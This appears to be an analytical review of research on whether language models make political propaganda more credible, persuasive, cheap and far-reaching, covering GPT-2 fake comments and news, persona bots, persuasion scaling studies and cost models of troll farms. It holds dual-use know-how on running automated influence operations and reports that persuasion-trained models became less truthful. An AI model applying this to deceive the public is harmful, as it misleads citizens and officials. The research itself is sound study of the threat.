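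CTEC planned to survey extremism experts and non-experts on whether they could tell real texts from fake ones. Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024) later ran a similar test in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*. Their judges were academics who had published research on the language of the Islamic State (ISIS) and incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. CREST's guide to the work for practitioners, *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, reports that when the experts didn't know a machine had written some of the texts, they attributed fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87% of their evaluations, compared with 86% for genuine ones. When they did know, they were only slightly better than guessing.

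The guide also reports that a lot of the output was "junk" that nobody would believe. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the jargon made small corrections, such as fixing inconsistencies, and longer texts needed more correction. Only a small minority was highly credible without editing. The 87% is therefore best read as a result for a model working with a knowledgeable person, who could write the propaganda without the model but saves time by using it.

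McGuffie and Newhouse, who both worked on the 2019 study, later described it as evidence of a threat that exceeded troll farms in speed, scale and ease of use. A model does write faster than a shift of employees, but the IRA's staff also ran personas and talked with real users. CTEC tried neither, and it didn't test persuasion or reach. It did find that Grover, the 2019 detector, missed most of the text from its fine-tuned models. In a more recent assessment published by the Hudson Institute, Broekaret and Clarke conclude that AI makes likely activities such as writing propaganda only moderately more dangerous, though small gains in efficiency can add up.

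### A person

Hobbyists imitated the easiest target, a single public figure with many archived posts. For *Trumpy*, a developer known as teticio fine-tuned GPT-2 on 32,000 of Donald Trump's tweets, using the same model size as FireEye. The bot posted on Twitter every hour, using a recent Trump tweet as its starting point, and replied to people who wrote to it.

The demonstrations included no measurements, but some of the developer's observations fit what controlled studies later found. He tried larger versions of GPT-2 and dropped them because they repeated Trump's old tweets word for word. Wang and Li also found in their experiments that larger versions copied more. The bot's replies often missed the point, and he blamed the training data, which consisted of separate tweets that didn't answer one another and so gave the model few examples of how Trump responds to others.

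Trumpy ran in public on Twitter. Its followers seemed to be split between Trump's supporters and people who wanted him impeached, and some may have enjoyed it as parody. One fairly prominent user got into an exchange of insults involving the bot. At other times it got stuck in conversations with other bots. Twitter blocked the account several times, and the developer deleted some offensive posts. These events don't show how many people took the bot for a human, let alone for Trump. TweepFake, a dataset that researchers use to test detectors, later included tweets from similar bots.

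### A news site

NotRealNews is the only one of these GPT-2 projects said to have reached a large audience. Surya Dantuluri fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on hundreds of thousands of news articles and published the output on a network of linked sites for about seven months. In *NotRealNews.net*, Dantuluri reports that the network got 12 million impressions across Facebook, Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, and also gives a figure of 3.1 million views.

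Dantuluri reported both figures himself. An impression usually means only that a link appeared on someone's screen, and a view may mean little more, so neither measures how many people read or believed an article. His account of his readers is more useful than his totals. He interviewed many of them and found that they shared articles because the headline and picture suited a story they already believed. Articles on local politics did well in Facebook groups, but very few people, if any, read to the end. He describes the model's text as "barely coherent".

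If Dantuluri is right, the quality of the writing had little effect on how far the headlines spread. A person could have written them in an afternoon, and readers would have shared them just the same. The project suggests that bad text can spread when people don't read it, but it didn't include a comparison with human-written articles. It also didn't test whether the headlines changed any opinions, and Dantuluri's interviews suggest that they mostly reached people who already agreed. He later removed the pages from search engines because of safety concerns.

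### A citizen

The most complete of the early demonstrations came from Max Weiss, a 21-year-old undergraduate at Harvard. US federal agencies invite public comments on many decisions and must consider the relevant ones. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on internet regulation, and more than 21 million of them showed signs of coming from programs that swapped synonyms within fixed sentences. Analysts could identify those comments afterwards by their repeated patterns. Weiss wanted to know what would happen if every comment were different. He had studied advocacy groups, and he told the Harvard Gazette that they spent a lot of time and energy getting high-quality comments from real people (*Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments*, 2020).

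For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss submitted generated comments to a consultation on Idaho's proposal to impose work requirements on recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, adapted to refer to Idaho. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and submitted the 1,001 most coherent and relevant over four days in October 2019. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments received by the agency running the consultation. When the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew them all.

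CommunityLM's outputs were too short to show whether a small model can produce an argument. Many of the comments Weiss generated gave reasons: people would lose coverage, they would be unable to manage the paperwork, and the state would pay more to run the scheme. Some of these resembled arguments that courts had accepted against work requirements elsewhere. The model was trained on thousands of earlier comments, and Weiss reports no check on how much wording it copied from them. Its output also included invented people, such as a social worker with 35 years of experience in Idaho. Most of the generated comments opposed the work requirements, as most of the training comments had.

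For the reader test, Weiss recruited 198 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The 108 who correctly sorted at least five of six easy examples went on to the main test. Each judged whether 20 comments were written by the bot or by a person, drawn from a pool of 50 of each. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing.

| Comment by | Raters answered "human" | Raters answered "bot" |
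|---|---|---|
| The bot | 68.89% | 31.11% |
| Other people | 66.67% | 33.33% |

The raters couldn't distinguish the two groups and answered "human" about two-thirds of the time for both. The 31% alone therefore doesn't show that the bot was unusually deceptive.

Some of the reasons the generated comments passed as human are specific to this test. Weiss had thrown out about half of those he read, so the raters never saw the model's worst output. The comments were under 500 characters, and raters spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. The real comments were also poor examples of human writing. Some still contained the instruction "Insert Comment Here" from a campaign template, and raters often took these for the bot's. Comments to an agency are also formulaic, which makes them easier for a small model to imitate. The experiment is good evidence that, in 2019, selected short comments from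 GPT-2 could pass as human to hurried readers who had only the text to judge by.

The experiment provides less evidence about detection. The website began refusing connections from Weiss's computer after 897 comments, but probably because of the traffic, and no one ran a detector on the text. The experiment also didn't show whether the comments would have persuaded officials, because Weiss withdrew them before they could affect the decision. Making up 55% of the comments wouldn't have given them 55% of the influence anyway, because an agency doesn't count comments as votes. Fake comments are more certain to be read than posts from a fake Twitter account, because officials are obliged to read what arrives, so a flood of them could do harm just by wasting officials' time. Weiss estimated that the whole operation, without the survey, cost less than $100.

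### A persona

Six years later, Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, did not fine-tune his models. He ran three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and Gemini Nano, a smaller model that Google builds into its Chrome browser, all on ordinary hardware. He wrote eight personas as short lists of traits covering ideology, communication style, tone and whether to agree or disagree. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational.

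Four models, each using the same eight personas, replied to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In one condition, the model answered the original post. In the other, it answered the comment that had changed the original poster's mind, so it had an argument to rebut. The models produced 11,520 replies, and none was a refusal.

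Another model, the open-weight Qwen3-30B, did all the judging. It scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the persona's style, tone and political stance, and the average of the three was the reply's persona fidelity. Every generating model averaged above 4. The choice of model explained about 5% of the variation in these scores or less, while the personas differed a good deal, which is why Olejnik concludes that the persona matters more than the model. The two far-right personas illustrate this. When the aggressive, sarcastic one argued with an opponent, the judge marked between 94% and 97% of its replies as extreme, depending on the model. For the empathetic, analytical one, the share was between 37% and 67%. (The model clearly mattered for that one as well.)

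Having an opponent made the output more extreme with every model:

| Model | Extreme replies to the original post | Extreme replies to an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 49.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.5% | 85.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.4% | 69.2% |

These figures cover only the four far-left and far-right personas. A reply counted as extreme if the judge rated its rhetoric as intense and found cues typical of the ideology, such as nationalist themes. The models had instructions to be extreme and followed them more fully when they had someone to argue with, rather than drifting from moderate views to radical ones.

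Olejnik also reports that adherence to the persona's ideology rose in arguments. He calculated it as:

ideology score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence is how well the content fits the ideology, on the same scale of 1 to 5. The marker is 1 if the reply contains the typical cues and 0 if it doesn't. Because intensity and the marker also define an extreme reply, the ideology score tends to rise with extremity, and the two results partly overlap.

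The larger uncertainty is whether the judge was accurate. It was given the persona's description and decided whether the reply matched, but its scores may reflect a caricature of, for example, an angry far-right user. If the generating models reproduce the same caricature, their replies will score well but might still sound wrong to anyone who knows such people. The judge, Qwen3-30B, was also one of the four models tested, though it doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, which got the lowest persona scores. When Olejnik repeated the judging with the randomness turned off, the scores barely changed, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was accurate. Only human readers could settle whether the replies seem authentic, and he deliberately used none.

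Olejnik concludes that fully automated influence operations are now technically feasible, but he worked offline and automated only the writing and grading of single replies of about 300 characters. He didn't have to maintain accounts or attract an audience, and he didn't measure persuasion. The eight personas also can't represent every political view. Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Will They Go?* that open models differ in the range of political opinion they will express, and that they typically write left-leaning posts more readily.

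### From fine-tuning to prompting

In 2019, imitating a new voice meant fine-tuning a new model. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, recall that fine-tuning GPT-2 took hours without top-class hardware and that each resulting model was brittle, so nobody could easily turn CTEC's white supremacist model into an Islamist one. GPT-3 needed only a few example texts in the prompt, and they found its output markedly better than GPT-2's. Olejnik's personas needed no examples, because by 2025 developers routinely trained models to follow instructions. Changing a persona from far left to far right meant editing a line of its description.

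Prompted models still tend to exaggerate the style they imitate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitating Democratic and Republican users used more hashtags and emojis than the real users. Adding examples to the prompt generally brought the models closer to the users' style. Pagan and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions imitated social-media users less well than the corresponding base models. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did no better than an 8-billion-parameter one. The toxicity of the replies was one of the most reliable signs that a model had written them, and on X and Reddit it became relatively more important after the researchers improved the prompts. Instruction tuning, which makes a model easy to direct, also seems to make it sound less like an ordinary angry person.

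Fine-tuning still has some use. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) used it to make Llama 2 write like commenters on polarised Reddit forums. Most of the models in these comparisons were small, and the stronger ones of late 2026 may need less help with style. Models already need much less help with stance. FireEye needed archives of troll posts to make GPT-2 express political views, whereas Olejnik needed a few lines of description.

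## Whether readers believe the posts and whether opinions move

Weiss's raters couldn't tell GPT-2's comments from those of real people, but he didn't ask whether they believed the comments or agreed with them afterwards. Other researchers have tested both, mostly with texts longer than a tweet. They found that people often believe machine-written political text and sometimes change their minds after reading it, though a text can do well on one measure and badly on another.

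### Three separate outcomes

A reader may take a text for human writing, find it credible, or change an opinion because of it. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a machine-written post reads "The county closed four polling places and told nobody", and four people see it:

- One assumes that a neighbour wrote it but thinks the neighbour has got it wrong. The post has passed as human without being credible.
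- Another sees it on an account that openly posts automated election notices. She knows that a program wrote it and believes it anyway.
- A third takes it for human writing and believes it, but he has distrusted the county for years, so his opinion stays where it was.
- The last doesn't trust the post at all, yet when a pollster calls a week later, she rates the county's elections as slightly less fair than she would have before.

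Each outcome needs its own question and its own comparison.

| Outcome | Typical question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Taken for human | Did a person or a program write this? | Human texts mixed in with the machine's |
| Found credible | How believable is this? | Ratings of a similar text by a person |
| Opinion changes | How far do you support this policy? | The answers of people who read nothing |

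It is easy to overlook that measures of credibility and agreement need a baseline. If two-thirds of readers find a fake news story credible, that means little without knowing how many find a real story credible, because plenty of people distrust real news too. Similarly, if half the readers of a post agree with it, many of them may have agreed before reading it.

### Whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories

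In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran three experiments on how credible people found GPT-2's writing. They used the model as published, without fine-tuning it on partisan text, and they tested news stories rather than posts. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access to the larger versions.

Between July and September 2019, researchers gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences of a *New York Times* report about North Korea's anger over a cargo ship that the United States had seized, and the model wrote the rest. They kept the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts and showed each participant a single story. They tested three model sizes, with about 500 Mechanical Turk workers for each.

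Solaiman and colleagues report that about 66% of readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. One story from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article.

The 66% is surprising given what people read. In one story from the 355-million-parameter model, an ambassador mentions "game-show celebrations" in connection with a nuclear test. In another, the congressman Ted Lieu chairs a committee that doesn't exist, and a third explains "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* lists the last two as examples of obvious errors that the team screened out, yet both appear in the stories it lists as experimental treatments. Many readers must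 have skimmed past such oddities or forgiven them. They may also have judged the story by its opening, which was genuine *Times* reporting in every version.

A later experiment used stories that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, a script removed stray advertisements, and 200 people per model read one story each. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were all above the middle of the scale, at 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The gap between the two larger models was small enough to be due to chance. These scores can't be compared with the earlier percentages, so the two experiments don't show how much hand-picking helped.

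Participants' explanations suggest that model size didn't make a bigger difference because larger models mainly improved accuracy, while readers cared more about whether a story was believable. Several noticed mistakes or missing sources but still rated the story credible because the events seemed plausible. One said it "Sounds like something Trump would let happen". Others couldn't follow the story's logic, and some suspected "fake news".

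None of the participants said they thought a machine had written the story, not even those who suspected it was fake. Kreps and colleagues conclude that people are largely unable to distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing. Their evidence is indirect, because in the first two experiments they asked how credible each story was, not who or what had written it. In 2019, it may not have occurred to people that a machine could have written the stories.

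The remaining experiment, the largest, was about partisanship. The 1.5-billion-parameter model continued the first sentence of three reports on migrants travelling towards the US border, one each from the Huffington Post (left), the Associated Press (centre) and Fox News (right). Democrats were less likely than Republicans to find the stories credible, including the human-written ones. College graduates and people who read the news online every day were also harder to convince. In the earlier experiment with the *Times* story, more than half the participants had a degree, compared with about a third of Americans, and at least half were Democrats. A more typical group might therefore have found those stories even more credible.

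GPT-2's stories could be credible, but reading them did little to change anyone's views on policy. Republicans favoured a longer border wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever version they had read.

This is only weak evidence that GPT-2 can't persuade. The stories reported events rather than arguing for a policy, and one ended with a passage about the president of Ukraine. Most Americans had also made up their minds about the wall long before. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain add that the IRA was trying to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them. The question about the wall could hardly have detected entrenchment, since someone who already "strongly" favoured it had no stronger answer to give.

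### Whether short posts pass and convince

Spitale and colleagues tested tweets rather than news stories. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, they showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries a mixture of true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and the rest by GPT-3. Participants couldn't tell which were which. They were slightly worse at recognising that a tweet was false when GPT-3 had written it (an average score of 0.89) than when a person had (0.92). That difference is unlikely to be due to chance but small, and participants recognised most of the false tweets from either source.

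*Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* tested something closer to a partisan bot, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on comments and replies from 16 Reddit forums. The study compared this model with the unaltered one, each with and without a prompt that named the forum and the discussion. For each of ten comments, sixteen people rated four machine-written replies and the real one, shown in random order without labels. Replies from the fine-tuned model with the prompt averaged 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, and the real replies averaged 3.71.

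The researchers conclude that a fine-tuned model can be more credible than real users. But they measured credibility by asking how human-like a reply looked, which doesn't show whether anyone believed it. They also describe the replies as persuasive, though they didn't ask about anyone's opinions. Their only other scale measured how provocative a reply was, and the unaltered model with the prompt scored highest on it, at 4.03.

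The result is weak evidence even about whether the model's replies can pass for human. With sixteen people rating ten replies, each version of the model received at most 160 ratings. If ratings typically differed from one another by about a point, a gap of 0.16 could easily arise by chance. Ten comments are also too few to represent political argument on Reddit, and the real replies to those ten may have been unusually poor.

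The descriptions of the training also contradict each other. In one, the team used a single graphics processor. In the other, it used eight and made fewer passes through the data. The model's stated size is 7 billion parameters in one place and 43.54 billion in another. It is plausible that a fine-tuned model's replies can look human, because Weiss found the same with a far smaller model, but this experiment adds little to his evidence.

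### Whether GPT-3's propaganda changed opinions

*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested GPT-3 on six tasks from disinformation campaigns. With little human help, GPT-3 did best at writing many short variations on a theme, which an operation with many fake accounts needs. The researchers tested persuasion with GPT-3's messages about sanctions on China and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. After survey respondents read five short messages on sanctions, which people had selected from GPT-3's output, the share opposed to sanctions doubled.

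A doubling can mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 25% to 50%, so how impressive the result is depends on the starting point. Because the messages were selected, the study also tested a model working with an editor. But its design usefully resembles social media in that respondents read several short messages arguing for the same side.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3 with professional propagandists. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert propaganda campaigns that were probably linked to the Russian or Iranian state. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic after being given one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. The team chose articles over tweets to make the task harder, because language models tend to write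 worse as a text gets longer.

The researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. They reduced each original article to one claim, such as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". Each respondent first rated their agreement with the claims on four of the topics without reading anything about them, which provided the comparison. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated their agreement with the claims on those topics.

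| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unselected articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original articles. After a person read the output and discarded the two failures, most of the gap disappeared and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The effects were similar across parties, ages and other groups.

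The 52.7% figure needs more caution because the researchers chose the best article on each topic after seeing which one had produced the most agreement in the survey. Some articles come out ahead by luck, so this method exaggerates how persuasive the winners are. A propagandist would have to test the articles on people first to make the same choice, and the winners would probably do a little worse the next time.

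The effects are large partly because the survey asked whether Saudi Arabia had promised money for the wall. Few Americans would have had a view on that, so a single article can easily give them one. Changing their minds about the wall itself is much harder, as the experiment by Kreps and colleagues showed. Respondents also read the article and answered the questions in the same survey, so the figures don't show how long the belief lasted.

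In this study too, some readers agreed with an article they didn't trust. Only 38.7% of those who read the original propaganda thought it trustworthy, but 47.4% agreed with its claim. GPT-3's articles were rated about as well or better on measures like trustworthiness. Some of the readers who agreed with an article they distrusted would have agreed anyway, so this doesn't prove that distrusted text persuades people. But a low credibility rating doesn't reliably show that propaganda is harmless.

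### Whether a model as small as GPT-2 can persuade

GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, so we can't infer much about small models from its success. The best evidence on the effect of size comes from *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which compared 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters up to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Those two were among the strongest models available when the experiment was run in April and May 2024. GPT-2 wasn't among the 24, but its four sizes fall within the range tested.

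The researchers fine-tuned the 22 open-weight models on the same 10,000 examples of general instructions and answers, so that no model would benefit from better instruction training. They didn't train any model to persuade. Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words in support of each of ten policy positions. One position was that people should have to work to receive Medicaid, a policy that most of Weiss's generated comments opposed.

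The study sampled 25,982 US adults. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. Participants were randomly assigned to read a message from a model (75%), a message by a human writer that had proved persuasive in earlier research (5%), or nothing (20%). Everyone then rated their support for the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

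A message from a model of average size raised average support by 5.77 points over the group that read nothing, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If people who read nothing rated a position 50 on average, readers would rate it about 56. Many people moving slightly could produce this change, so it doesn't mean that 6% of readers changed sides. The figure also can't be compared with the 19.1 points in the GPT-3 study, which counted people who moved into agreement.

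In their main analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to the effect and the natural logarithm of the parameter count:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten times as many parameters add about 2.9 points. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters would gain as much as going from 70 to 700 billion, so each further point takes far more parameters than the last. A curve that flattens out sooner fitted the data better still, and it implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion. The team hadn't originally planned to compare curves, and another curve that fitted only somewhat worse would allow a gain of up to 5 points. But direct comparisons between models support the flatter curve. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus weren't significantly more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model,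 and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a similar pattern in other experiments, in which larger models generally persuade better but with diminishing returns.

The more useful finding for GPT-2 is that larger models may persuade better mainly because they reliably write something that makes sense. The researchers gave each message one point for being in understandable English, one for being on topic and one for arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 points or fewer had no estimated persuasive effect, and nearly all the persuasion came from models that averaged between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers took these scores into account, size no longer made a significant difference. The study wasn't designed to prove this explanation, and another quality that improves with size might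 be responsible, but the explanation fits the results for the smallest model. Its messages were often incoherent or off topic, and readers were much more likely to recognise them as a machine's.

A model of GPT-2's size can therefore probably persuade readers to the extent that it stays coherent and on one side. GPT-2 is more likely to do this over two sentences than over 200 words, especially if a person discards the failures, as Weiss did. Copying real tweets would also help. About two-thirds of the CommunityLM posts that Jiang's team checked were real tweets, which are presumably about as coherent and persuasive as other partisan tweets.

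Current models with about a billion parameters were trained on hundreds of times as much text as GPT-2, so they should become incoherent less often, though this is an inference. Among the 24 models, the amount of training text predicted persuasiveness much less well than the number of parameters did.

After adjusting for model size, the models typically differed by about 1 point, while individual messages differed by about 3.4 points. Someone who could find out which messages work would therefore gain more from choosing among them than from switching to another model of the same size.

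The average effect of 5.77 points might be smaller with other issues or a different sample. The researchers chose issues on which earlier work had shown that people could be persuaded, and avoided those where opinion was already close to one end of the scale. Even among the chosen issues, the effect varied, and was smaller on affirmative action than on healthcare for veterans. The sample also had a higher share of liberals, Democrats and women than the country as a whole. The choice of issues and the makeup of the sample are less likely to change the comparison between small and large models.

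### Training a model to persuade

Training or better instructions can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and a larger team tested this in a study published in *Science* in December 2025. Beckwith reports in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* that nearly 77,000 people talked with one of 19 models, in conversations that covered hundreds of political issues. Training the models to persuade increased their effect by as much as 51%, and simple changes to the prompt increased it by as much as 27%. Using a larger model or giving it information about the user made only a small difference. After the training, even small open-weight models could rival the leading ones.

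Those percentages are relative. If a conversation with an untrained model moved people's opinions by a hypothetical 6 points, a 51% increase would bring that to about 9.

The models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with information, which accounted for about half of the variation in their effects. But the training and prompts that made models more persuasive often made them less truthful. That would be a serious problem for a company that sells a chatbot, but a propagandist might not mind, although false claims, unlike opinions, can be fact-checked.

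The finding about size probably applies to social-media posts, because the experiment with single messages suggested the same thing. The finding about training is harder to apply, because fine-tuning on partisan posts has a different aim, which is to predict what partisans write. Much of that is addressed to people who already agree with them. The IRA's posts on Facebook and Instagram, for example, mostly built solidarity within a group. A model that imitates such posts well sounds like a member of the group, which may help to attract followers but doesn't necessarily persuade opponents.

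The angry tone that fine-tuning supplies may not make posts much more persuasive either. In their experiment with 24 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the amount of emotional language in the messages nor the amount of moral language predicted how persuasive a model was. Their messages were short essays, and outrage may work differently in a tweet. But a tweet has little room for the facts that made the chatbots effective, and the samples that Rahman and colleagues published from their troll-farm model were largely outrage and hashtags.

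A post also isn't interactive, but this may matter less than it seems. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive exchanges designed to make people think the issue through. Neither alternative was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found that GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but that tailoring them to the individual didn't make them significantly more persuasive. If a generic message works about as well as a tailored one, an influence operation doesn't need personal data on its readers, and even a simple model can write generic messages.

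Attention is probably a bigger difference between these experiments and social media. Survey participants had agreed to read what the researchers gave them, and many studies dropped those who failed an attention check. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for a second or two, see that the account belongs to the other political side and move on. The effect of one short post, even a coherent one, is therefore likely to be well below the 5.77 points for a 200-word message.

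Goldstein and colleagues point out that their figures are for a single article, while a propagandist with a language model could make the same claim many times in different words. Readers might take the repetition for the independent views of many people. Adding up the effects of single messages can't show how much effect this repetition would have. Ten posts might have less than ten times the effect of one, because readers grow bored or suspicious, or more, because a claim seems truer when it appears to come from many sources.

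## Whether cheap text makes propaganda more effective

Language models make it cheap to repeat a claim in many different wordings. For this to make propaganda more effective, four things have to be true:

1. Writing is a large part of what a campaign costs.
2. A model's text is usable with little editing.
3. More posts reach more people.
4. The people they reach change their opinions, or their sense of what other people think.

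If writing gets cheaper but the extra posts don't reach anyone, the propagandist has saved some money and gained no influence.

### What a usable post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared the cost of having people write posts with the cost of having them check a model's posts. He took his figures from press reports and job adverts for the Internet Research Agency and a later Russian operation, Cyber Front Z. Workers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Averaged over those ranges, a post cost 44 cents.

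If w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, a human-written post costs w / L. With a model, each usable post costs:

(w / (α × L) + c) / p

Here α is how many times faster a person can produce and check a machine-written post than write one from scratch, c is the computing cost of generating it, and p is the share of the model's posts that are usable, with or without a light edit. Dividing by p spreads the cost of the discarded posts over the usable ones.

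In the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour and gets through machine-written posts six times as fast, while computing costs about one cent a post. A human-written post then costs 36.5 cents. (The average over all combinations is higher because slow, well-paid workers make some posts very expensive.)

| Usable share of the model's posts | Posts checked for each one used | Cost per usable post | Compared with writing by hand |
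|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 7.1 cents | 81% cheaper |
| 75% | 1.3 | 9.4 cents | 74% cheaper |
| 50% | 2 | 14.2 cents | 61% cheaper |
| 25% | 4 | 28.3 cents | 22% cheaper |
| 15% | 6.7 | 47.2 cents | 29% dearer |

Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, a model began to save money when 25% of its posts were usable, though the break-even point plausibly ranged from 12% to 51%. When 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million tweets saved about $3 million on average, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The break-even point depends mostly on α. Musser based his range for α on programmers using coding assistants, and people who check propaganda may be quicker or slower.

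The earlier demonstrations suggest rough values for p. Weiss kept 48% of the GPT-2 comments he read, which would have made each one about 60% cheaper than writing by hand. Kreps and colleagues kept only three or four of every 20 news stories, which is near or below the break-even point. Both chose the best output, and a propagandist might accept worse. With GPT-3, Goldstein and colleagues had to discard only two of 18 propaganda articles. So for short texts the premise about editing was roughly true even in 2019, and it holds more clearly for newer models.

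Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. If 75% of the model's posts were usable, free computing would only lower the cost per post from 9.4 to 8.1 cents. An operation that stopped checking posts would save far more, because each post would cost about a cent. If it had spent $600 on fine-tuning a model, it would recover the money after about 1,400 posts. Musser expects most campaigns to keep a reviewer, but notes that a campaign that only wants to distract people may not need one.

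He also estimated when fine-tuning pays for itself if people do check the posts. He assumed that a $600 fine-tuned open model produces usable posts 85% of the time, and that a commercial model is equally good but its developer catches the operator about once every thousand posts. Each time, the operator spends between half an hour and two hours setting up a new account. Under these assumptions, the fine-tuned model becomes cheaper after roughly 130,000 posts. Training a large model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts.

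### Writing as a share of the budget

Musser's model covers only the cost of content, and he notes that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more. As a rough estimate, the IRA's 10.4 million tweets would have cost about $4.6 million to write at his average price of 44 cents each, less than a fifth of its budget of more than $25 million. Cutting the writing cost by two-thirds would have saved about an eighth of the budget. The true shares could be higher, because the IRA also wrote for Facebook and Instagram, or lower, because some of the tweets were probably copies or retweets.

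The saving may matter more to an organisation that already has its accounts and staff. Musser considers this kind of organisation, which has already paid the fixed costs and only has to decide how to produce the next post. For a small group with no staff, the saving makes it possible to attempt a campaign it couldn't otherwise afford.

But a language model saves an operation little on articles that it would otherwise copy. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet. Some appeared under the wrong author's name, including one on migration credited to a professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write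 posts promoting the site.

### Who saw the IRA's tweets

The best evidence on reach comes from the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign, the operation that the GPT-2 experiments copied. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts from their timelines. They counted a post as an exposure if it appeared in a user's timeline, whether or not the user read it.

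They estimate from this sample that at least 32 million Americans could have seen an IRA post in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of four IRA posts a day in their timelines, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical respondent had no IRA posts. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as over the whole period, the top 1% averaged about 280 IRA posts a day and the bottom 90% averaged about one every 11 days.

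Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. As in Freelon and Lokot's study of replies, the operation mostly reached people who already agreed with its personas.

If the IRA had tripled its output and its exposures had tripled too, the average would have risen from four posts a day to 12, still far below the 106 from news media. Exposures probably would not have grown as fast as output, though. 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the IRA content in people's timelines, and most of that content arrived because ordinary users retweeted it. Few respondents followed the accounts themselves, so more posts from accounts that nobody retweeted would have made little difference.

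A better argument for volume is that each post is another chance to write something people want to share. A model lets an operator make more attempts and learn from the ones that do well. This would most help the few accounts that already have an audience.

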